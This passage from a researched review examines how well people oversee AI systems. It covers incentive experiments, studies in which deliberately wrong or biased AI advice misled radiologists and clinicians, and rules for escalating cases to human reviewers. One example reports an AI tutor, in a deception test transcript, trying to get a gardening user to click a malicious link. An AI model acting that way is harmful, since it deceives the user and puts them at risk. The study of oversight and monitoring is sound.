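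This works only if workers can't tell planted mistakes from natural ones, and if both are about equally easy to find. The employer must also know the right answers to the planted tasks and make sure that a planted mistake never takes effect if the worker misses it. That is simple enough for data labelling, but a hospital would need to be very careful about planting false results among those of real patients.

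Wharton's summary recommends another approach, which is to choose an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. People can then concentrate on the weak ones, as EarSpeak's user Amna did when she learned to draw no conclusions from its silence. An employer could also pay people for thinking independently, and Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tried this. They start from the observation that a rational person accepts an AI's advice whenever

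P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose the reward is 6 pence, there is no penalty and the effort costs the equivalent of 1 penny. A person who would be right 85% of the time will then accept the answer of an AI that is right only 70% of the time, because the extra 15 points of accuracy would earn them only 0.9 pence on average.

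Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. For each image, participants saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. Another earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 more if they had classified the image themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 more if they had classified the image themselves, but they could earn this bonus only when the AI's confidence was low.

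| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people are better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses made people accept the AI's answers much less often. The bonus on every image also encouraged cheating. Participants often chose to "solve" a task and then entered the AI's answer, and some said they did it for the money.

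The gains in accuracy are much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but this depends on how they weighted participants. With 60 people in each group, differences this small relative to the spread between individuals would normally be indistinguishable from chance. The targeted bonus also slowed people down, to an average of about 15 right answers in the five minutes, compared with about 16 for those without a bonus. It would therefore be worth using only where accuracy matters more than speed.

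### When low reliability raises scrutiny

A worse AI can make people check more only if they know it is worse. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment knew because the instructions told them. Qi and Wang point out that outside an experiment, people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice, and the AI may change before they have learned much. A hospital that wants its staff to be more careful with a weak AI would do better to measure the AI's error rate and tell them than to wait for them to notice.

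People also need enough attention and money to check. In Schuler's experiments, participants used an automated aid to look for threats in images while also performing a tracking task. They adjusted well to how reliable the aid was, but knowingly gave up some accuracy in finding threats to attend to the tracking. A nurse with a full ward faces the same choice, and may have good reasons to leave a doubtful answer unchecked.

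Finally, the person has to be good at the task. Extra scrutiny from someone who is often wrong may replace more right answers than wrong ones, and working with an AI can erode the skill that checking requires. *The Institutional Window (2026)* models staff who gain skill by working through cases the AI gets wrong, and lose it on cases they leave to the AI. To keep their skill constant, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

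h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's error rate, φ is how fast people learn and γ is how fast they forget. If φ and γ are equal, staff have to work through 80% of cases when the AI is wrong 25% of the time, and 95% when it is wrong 5% of the time. The share is higher for the more reliable AI because staff see fewer failures to learn from. The difference is much smaller if people also learn by checking right answers. If they learn half as much from those as from failures, the shares are 62% and 66%.

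People who have spent years accepting a good AI's answers may lose the ability to recognise mistakes. If an update then makes the AI worse, telling them to check everything will make them spend more time on each case, but they may still miss the mistakes.

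## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Checking an AI's answer does little good unless the person can tell when the answer is wrong. Researchers measure how often people can do this by comparing people's answers with and without an AI's help. Some researchers have the AI give wrong answers on purpose.

### The average result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems are older than ChatGPT. On average, people did much better with an AI than alone (g = 0.64, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations), but the two together did slightly worse than whichever of them was better alone (g = −0.23).

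The losses came from decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed an average gain (g = 0.19). That gain is based on only 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer.

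The results also depended on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, working with it improved their results by 0.46. When the AI was better, working with it improved people's results by 0.74, but they still did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. So an AI that is worse than the people it advises can still help them, and on average the two together do better than either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an AI with the same accuracy, 73%, for both. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good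 at noticing the AI's mistakes, and the people judging reviews could barely tell fake ones from real ones.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this may be because the participants had no chance to learn. They reviewed the 74 papers that reported the 106 experiments. In the typical study, people made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right.

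Only 10 of the papers included feedback of that kind. When people saw explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better party alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, it seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from 24 comparisons and is compatible with no gain. No experiment varied only the feedback, so the studies that gave it may also have differed in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback makes explanations more useful, because an explanation can't help much until the reader has learned what the AI's explanations look like when it is wrong.

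Research on health care has found similar results on average. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Averages like these combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show how often people catch its mistakes. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new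 AI product, though no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates held over the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the very experienced ones on about 71%. Accepting every AI suggestion would have given 70%, so even the very experienced radiologists improved on the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

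*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* points out that the figures of around 80% are for radiologists who had correct advice, not for radiologists working alone. The drop therefore overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestion, because some of it comes from losing the help of correct advice.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares wrong advice with no advice. Nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI's markings and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23% when they saw the false marking. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each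 group made only 30 such readings in each condition, so the percentages are imprecise, but expertise seems to have protected these readers more than it protected the radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

Jabbour and colleagues ran a larger experiment, reported in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), on whether explanations help hospital clinicians spot a biased AI. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw an explanation with each of the AI's predictions.

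Predictions and explanations from the ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points above their baseline. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says the explanations openly showed the model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians had the information they needed to reject the predictions, but apparently didn't know how to interpret it.

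*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with no advice.

These experiments mostly used image classifiers or suggestions that the researchers wrote themselves. Language models could be harder to review because they can argue fluently for a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but none of the studies it covers tested it directly.

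Physicians can also fail to use a language model's good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* adds that physicians' performance improved modestly in a later trial of the same model, GPT-4, and that training physicians to use AI may bring larger improvements.

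### Answering before seeing the AI

If seeing the AI's answer leads people astray, an obvious remedy is to hide it until they have given their own. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), compared this protocol, which they call inhibition, with four others:

- Under the traditional protocol, people see the AI's answer from the start.
- Under displacement, they never see it. If the AI and the first person agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who knows nothing of either answer decides.
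- Replacement uses the AI alone.
- Foreclosure uses people alone.

The data came from four medical tasks. Fourteen radiologists classified 240 knee MRI scans as normal or abnormal, and 44 medical students and professionals read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs). Sixteen orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 spinal X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees diagnosed up to 90 short endoscopy videos.

| Protocol | MRI | ECG | X-ray | Endoscopy | Human judgments per case |
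|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreclosure (people alone) | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% | 1 |
| Replacement (AI alone) | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% | 0 |
| Traditional (AI shown from the start) | 84% | 82% | – | – | 1 |
| Inhibition (person answers first) | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% | 2 |
| Displacement (second person settles disagreements) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% | 1.3 to 1.4 |

Answering before seeing the AI's answer did people no harm, but in three of the four tasks they ended up less accurate than the AI alone. In the two tasks that allow a comparison, they also did worse than people who saw the AI's answer from the start, by 7 points for MRI and 16 for ECG. The meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues similarly found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than teams in which the clinician and the AI handed the case from one to the other.

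The problem in the MRI study seems to have been that the radiologists defended their first answers, including the wrong ones. They disagreed with the AI on 32% of the scans. Each scan was either normal or abnormal, so either they or the AI were right each time, and the accuracies imply that the AI was right slightly more often. After seeing the AI's answer, the radiologists were right on only about 47% of these contested scans, assuming they kept the answers that the AI had agreed with. A second radiologist who had seen neither answer would have been right on about 78% of them.

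Displacement is also attractive because it amounts to a majority vote among two people and an AI, and an AI that is wrong on 22% of the X-rays is accurate enough to supply one of the votes. Three orthopaedists of the same ability would do about as well if they made their errors independently, but they would need at least two readings per case instead of 1.4, so the AI saves labour here without reducing accuracy.

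The second person has to be competent, though. People reading ECGs were right only 54% of the time, so letting one of them settle disagreements gave a worse result than using the AI alone. People and the AI may also find the same cases hard. For endoscopy, accuracy under displacement was 85%, lower than the 89% calculated by assuming independent errors.

Nobody has tried displacement on these tasks with real second readers. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by drawing at random from people's existing answers. A real second reader who receives only contested cases would soon realise this and might read them differently. The confidence intervals for this protocol reflect the number of simulated draws, so more draws would narrow them without adding evidence. With only 18 X-rays, a single image changes the AI's accuracy by more than 5 percentage points.

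### Making people stop and think

Another approach lets people see the AI's output but makes them reflect before they accept it. Designers call this a *cognitive forcing function*. Medicine and aviation have long used examples such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on an AI more than explanations did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) reported that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

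Ghosh and colleagues tested two reflection prompts on 214 people in the summer of 2025. Participants reviewed a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying the minutes of a meeting. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the five tasks. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

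People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Participants rated the what-if prompt as more helpful, so an institution that chose a prompt by asking its staff might choose the worse one.

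Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced over-reliance most effectively. Their adjusted analysis, which allows for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. People who looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. But compared with the unadjusted analysis, the adjusted one reverses the order of all four groups and the difference between tasks with and without errors. The researchers may have swapped the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers in the adjusted analysis, in which case it would support the prompt. As published, the two analyses can't both be right, and the experiment is weak evidence for any of these prompts.

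The assumptions prompt led more people to change their rating of whether the AI's work was ready to use, at least before adjustment. Someone who changes their rating hasn't necessarily found what is wrong with the work, even though the change is easy to measure and seems to suggest reflection.

### Showing the evidence instead of the answer

Both kinds of protocol try to change how people respond to an AI's answer. Another option is to show people only the evidence behind the answer. Jain and colleagues tested this on the 280 sentences for which their fact-checking AI had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time. Paid online raters saw some part of the AI's output in nine of the ten experiments and worked without it in the tenth.

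Raters who saw only the AI's search results and the passages it had quoted from web pages were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for raters without help. The evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. It made no real difference on sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, where accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did even better when the AI was right, at about 86%. But they did significantly worse than raters without help when it was wrong, and their overall performance did not reliably improve. Showing raters two opposed arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", had no clear effect.

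This is the clearest case so far of an unreliable AI helping people make better judgments. The AI got four in ten of these sentences wrong, but it still improved the accuracy of raters who were already better than it was. A passage it copied from a website may be accurate and relevant even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it, so the raters got new information and could form their own opinion. Individual raters were still far from reliable, at 73.3% accuracy, but other steps in the process can make up for some of their errors. When Jain and colleagues gave the evidence to the raters in the escalation process described earlier, accuracy on the full set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

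### When checking is easier than finding the answer

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., July 2026) shows how much evidence can help when the reviewer can check it quickly. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, an American court can grant the creditor a *default judgment*, but it must first verify that the papers are in order. In Los Angeles, a court attorney has about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

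They then built an assistant on GPT-4.1, a 2025 language model. The assistant marks whether the papers meet each requirement and quotes the passages it relies on. Software checks that each quotation appears in the file, and the reviewer can open the page it comes from. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant, and had up to 10 minutes per case.

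Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about 26% faster. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt and roughly half as many about the date of the last payment and the debtor's address. They accepted some of the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of its mistakes, and its correct recommendations improved their accuracy more than its wrong ones reduced it.

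The assistant alone was more accurate than the unassisted students on all seven requirements, so it was not weak compared with its reviewers. The students who used it were 1 to 3 points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven. This looks like complementarity, but margins that small could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement also came from rejecting fewer valid cases. Serious defects were rare. Of the 11 that should have prevented a judgment, students without the assistant caught 8 and those with it caught 9. The difference was larger for the 18 defects that should have reduced the amount, of which students without the assistant caught 11 and those with it caught 17. Both groups missed 3 of the 6 gaps in the record of who had owned the debt.

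These students caught most of the AI's mistakes while the radiologists caught few, probably because the students could check the AI's answers more easily. A case file has about 55 pages, and finding the date of the last payment may mean searching all of them, but checking a quoted date against the page takes seconds. The assistant saved the most time on requirements of this kind, and less on the ownership of the debt, where the reviewer has to reason about several documents. A radiologist can check a suggested BI-RADS category only by reading the mammogram again. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports more generally that the harder an AI's answer is to verify, the more readily people defer to it.

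People can also sometimes recognise a right answer they could not have produced. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players. In one part of the game, a team first answered on its own, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI agents before giving its final answer. Sixteen agents took part, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

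The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly chosen one of their two agents was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% they would have reached by picking the right agent whenever either was right. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both agents' answers, but the teams gave up a right answer for an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have done so. In 5.5% of cases, they found the right answer when neither they nor the agents had it at first.

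The players answered first, like the radiologists in the MRI study, but they didn't stick to their answers in the same way. About half the time they had no answer or weren't confident in it, and then they nearly always took an agent's answer. Knowing they were unsure put them in a better position to take advice than a radiologist who has just called a scan normal and has that judgment to defend.

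Teams were much worse at recognising their own mistake when an agent shared it. If one agent repeated the team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Teams that relied on the agents' confidence scores to choose were right only 52.3% of the time. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, making teams about 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

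The tournament was unusually favourable to teamwork. Its question writers looked for questions that people and AI systems find hard for different reasons, so each could make up for the other's weaknesses. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, and the best agent was nearly as accurate as the average team. A team with that agent for every question might have gained little from discussing its answers.

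In another part of the game, the agents could answer without asking anyone, and their team lost points for wrong answers. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have without muting, and those eight gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. But 73% of the decisions to mute came too late, often after the agent had already lost points.

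### Rare errors and long use

All these experiments were short, and most included far more AI errors than a hospital or court would tolerate in everyday use. The error rate affects the average harm. Suppose the results for hospital clinicians carried over to practice, with misleading predictions lowering accuracy by 11.3 points and ordinary ones raising it by 4.4. If the AI gave misleading predictions for 1 patient in 20, clinicians' overall accuracy would still rise by about 3.6 points. The harm would cancel out the benefit only if the predictions were misleading for about 28% of patients.

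However, the complacency described earlier may lead people to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. An experiment with many errors can therefore overestimate the average harm while underestimating the chance that any given error gets through.

Which cases the AI gets wrong also matters. Researchers who plant errors can put them anywhere, including in cases that any competent reader would get right alone. A real AI may fail mostly on cases that people would also get wrong without it.

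Practice also changes the results, but not always in the same direction. The quiz players got better at using their agents. When only one of their two agents was right, the rate at which they picked it rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Jain and colleagues' raters became better fact-checkers, with unassisted accuracy rising from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. By then, the AI's evidence no longer helped them on the low-confidence sentences, and seeing its full output, including verdicts and confidence, made them significantly less accurate than working alone. An institution that tested the assistant only on beginners would have kept using it after it had stopped helping or started reducing accuracy.

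People may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers checked whether physicians were copying the chatbot's assessments, but could not distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians who worked without it. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the result doesn't show what the physicians would have done with a wrong assessment.

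Measuring how often reviewers catch AI errors at realistic error rates takes many cases. If an AI is wrong on one mammogram in 100, a radiologist has to read about 1,200 to see 12 errors, the number Dratsch and colleagues included in a set of 40. Few volunteers will read 1,200 mammograms for an experiment, but a screening programme routinely reads that many.

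## Studies of whether escalation sends the right cases to people

Most organisations use AI partly so that people can look at fewer cases, though a screening programme may still have people read every mammogram. These organisations need a rule for choosing which cases people see. They can't simply choose the AI's mistakes, because those are known only after someone has found the right answers. The trigger for escalation has to be something the organisation can observe beforehand, and it helps only if it tends to appear when the AI is wrong.

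### Kinds of trigger

Most triggers are of one of these kinds:

- Low stated confidence. The AI attaches a probability to its answer, and answers below a set level go to a person. This is cheap, but an AI can be confident and wrong.
- Disagreement among repeated answers. The AI answers the same question many times, and scattered answers start a review. DeepMind's fact-checking model worked this way. The method can't catch a mistake that the AI makes every time.
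- Disagreement with a person. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, an AI and a person both read photographs of the back of the eye, and arbitration settled their disagreements. This took much less human reading than using two people, with comparable accuracy in some settings. It can catch confident mistakes, but someone has to look at every case, and it misses the mistakes that both readers make.
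- Signs that a case lies outside the range in which someone has validated the AI. The sepsis model that labels unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" uses this kind. It does nothing about mistakes on patients who look familiar.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration, the match between an AI's confidence and its success rate, isn't enough for deciding which cases to send to a person. Suppose an AI answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30 mistakes.

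Now suppose another AI gives 99% confidence to all its right answers and 98% to all its wrong ones. It is badly calibrated, but a rule that sends every answer below 98.5% to a person would escalate every mistake. This second AI has good *discrimination*, meaning its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

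Anyone with enough past cases can fix poor calibration by relabelling the scores, which in this example means reading 99% as 100% and 98% as 0%. Relabelling can't fix poor discrimination, because right and wrong answers that had the same score will still have the same score.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was a useful warning of errors on some tasks but not on another. On 191 questions from eight test sets, the model's stated confidence was a fairly good warning, with an AUROC of about 0.80, and the consistency of its repeated answers was a weaker one, at about 0.7. The model also read 306 transcripts and judged whether an AI assistant in them was behaving suspiciously. It was wrong on nearly one transcript in four, and its confidence gave almost no clue as to which. Xu and colleagues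 tried 39 ways of measuring and adjusting that confidence, and all had an AUROC close to 0.50, even though some were reasonably well calibrated after adjustment, with an average error of only about 5 percentage points.

### Rules for deciding who answers

The oldest deferral rule uses a single threshold. C. K. Chow analysed it in 1970. Count a wrong answer as a cost of 1 and a review as a cost of d. If the AI is right with probability p, accepting its answer costs 1 − p on average, so the case should go to a person when

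1 − p > d

If a review costs a tenth as much as a mistake, every answer with less than 90% confidence goes to a person.

This rule gives a review the same cost for every case, however likely the reviewer is to get that case wrong. If the reviewer errs with probability r on cases like this one, the condition becomes

1 − p > r + d

An AI that is only 60% sure of a diagnosis should keep the case if the available doctor would be right half the time. A case it is 95% sure of may be worth sending to a doctor who never gets such cases wrong, if the review takes little time and money.

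Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed ways to train software to make this comparison, an approach called *learning to defer*. The training data must include people's answers as well as the correct ones. Madras and colleagues trained the AI and the deferral rule together so that the AI could specialise in cases where the person was weak. Mozannar and Sontag treated "ask the person" as one more answer the system could give, and designed a training objective that leads to the best possible rule given enough data.

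Getting that data takes expert time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) studies how many expert evaluations an organisation needs in order to automate as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among released answers below a limit. A simple calculation shows that experts must check at least 59 randomly chosen released answers, and find no mistakes, to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of released answers are wrong. For a limit of 1%, they must check at least 299.

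### CoDoC, an early medical system

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presented CoDoC, a deferral system built mainly at Google and DeepMind. It works with a diagnostic AI that a hospital has bought and can't change, and uses only the score the AI gives each image.

1. The hospital collects past cases and records the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each, for example from a biopsy.
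2. For every score z, the software estimates how common that score is among patients with the disease, f₁(z), and among those without it, f₀(z). It also estimates how often clinicians call such patients positive, which is c₁(z) for those with the disease and c₀(z) for those without.
3. It calculates whether the clinicians do better than the AI at that score.
4. When a new image arrives, it goes to the clinicians if its score falls where they do better. They read it in the usual way, without the AI's output. Otherwise the AI's decision stands.

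The calculation in step 3 is

advantage(z) = λ·f₁(z)·[c₁(z) − A(z)] + (1 − λ)·f₀(z)·[A(z) − c₀(z)]

Here A(z) is 1 if the AI calls that score positive and 0 if it clears the patient, and λ sets how much catching disease matters compared with avoiding false alarms. When A(z) is 0, the first part measures the disease that clinicians would catch and the AI would miss, and the second part subtracts the false alarms that clinicians would add. Because a hospital may have few past cancer cases to learn from, the software smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. Smoothing worked better than searching directly for thresholds when data were scarce.

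Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women from two English breast-screening centres, 414 of whom were found to have cancer within 39 months. In England, two people read each mammogram, and a third gives an opinion if necessary.

| | Cancers detected | Women without cancer correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
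| CoDoC, set to detect more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The AI alone was worse than the two readers on both measures and missed more than a third of the cancers, but a process that used it did better than the readers without it. With the setting that reduces false alarms, human readings also fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. The paper's summary gives the reduction in false alarms as 25%, although the table implies about 20%. Either way, this comes close to what Ferrario and colleagues' argument lacked, since the AI was the weaker party, decided most cases, and improved the result.

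However, the readers had made their decisions years earlier, as part of an ordinary caseload. The researchers calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between each reader's decision and the AI's. This doesn't show how the same readers would have done if they had received only the cases CoDoC sent them.

CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested it with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people from three centres in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of the systems but did not help the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule would have helped, they gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and allowing it up to ten separate score ranges in which to defer. Even then, the two strongest systems hardly improved. Handing cases to the radiologists would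 not have helped much in any range of scores, so no rule based on the score alone could have worked.

This is a useful check for a hospital to make before it pays for a deferral system. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later, similar system for grading liver scarring, which reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74–92%. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the AI was better at early scarring.

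### Routing by confidence across many tasks

CoDoC dealt with one narrow task at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues tested whether routing would work across very different tasks. They collected 1,886 items from nine test sets, covering factual questions, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science, long stories and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. They dropped one set of 300 factual questions from the routing tests because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of those they tested. The model answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as its response. The researchers also collected answers from 420 paid online participants, with three to five people per question.

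They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and tested the result on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, or four more right answers than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of items. A perfect rule would have sent only those items to people and reached nearly 78% accuracy, so the routing rules achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the AI's confidence being too similar for right and wrong answers. That is certainly true of the deception transcripts, but the results on low-confidence questions suggest another reason.

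There were 122 such questions in the test set. The AI was right on only 46 of them, so low confidence did signal likely errors. But the majority answer among people was right on only 43. Sending all 122 to people would have corrected 19 of the AI's mistakes and lost 22 of its right answers. The trigger had found questions that were hard for both the AI and people. To be useful, it needed to find questions that were hard for the AI but easier for people, which is much harder to do with a confidence score.

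Xu and colleagues then gave participants *top-2 assistance* on these questions, showing them the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' average accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions that the AI had answered correctly, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. Participants took up the AI's suggestions 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. They also tended to favour the answer shown first, sometimes when the second was right.

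The 10-point rise also shrinks if a process uses the majority vote of several people on each question. The majority was right on 35.2% of the questions without the AI's help and 38.5% with it. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have replaced some of the benefit of asking more people.

The researchers also tried having the AI break each question into smaller ones and send people only the parts it was unsure of. Accuracy rose from 45% to 55% on questions that required looking up several facts, though there were only 20 of them. The method failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so the AI had no low-confidence answer on that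 point to send to a person.

Routing cases to people by type might work better than routing them by confidence. Xu and colleagues found that the factual questions people got right and the AI got wrong could all be answered with a single web search. In one set of transcripts, people caught attempts to manipulate the user socially, while the AI caught suspicious links and code. But the researchers found these patterns by reading the questions after they knew who had answered them correctly, and some patterns rest on about a dozen items, so someone would have to test them on new ones.

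### Routing true-or-false statements

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found a clearer gain from routing in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers derived this estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, which had no web access.

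In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers used the results to estimate V(x), the probability that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the estimate x. An AI that decided alone would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. People should therefore decide when

V(x) > max{x, 1 − x}

People did better than the AI when its estimate, x, was between 0.33 and 0.69. At an estimate of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while the AI could have done no better than chance. Outside that range, people did worse than if they had followed the AI.

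People also put in less effort when the AI looked confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 1 than when it was 0.5, but this did little harm to their accuracy. The researchers mostly blamed people's overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements participants rated certainly false, 29% were true.

The best policy, on these results, was for the AI to decide confident cases and for people to decide the rest with the AI's estimate in front of them. The researchers registered this policy and four others in advance, then tested them on 2,000 new participants:

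| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, with the estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the estimate | 74.7% |
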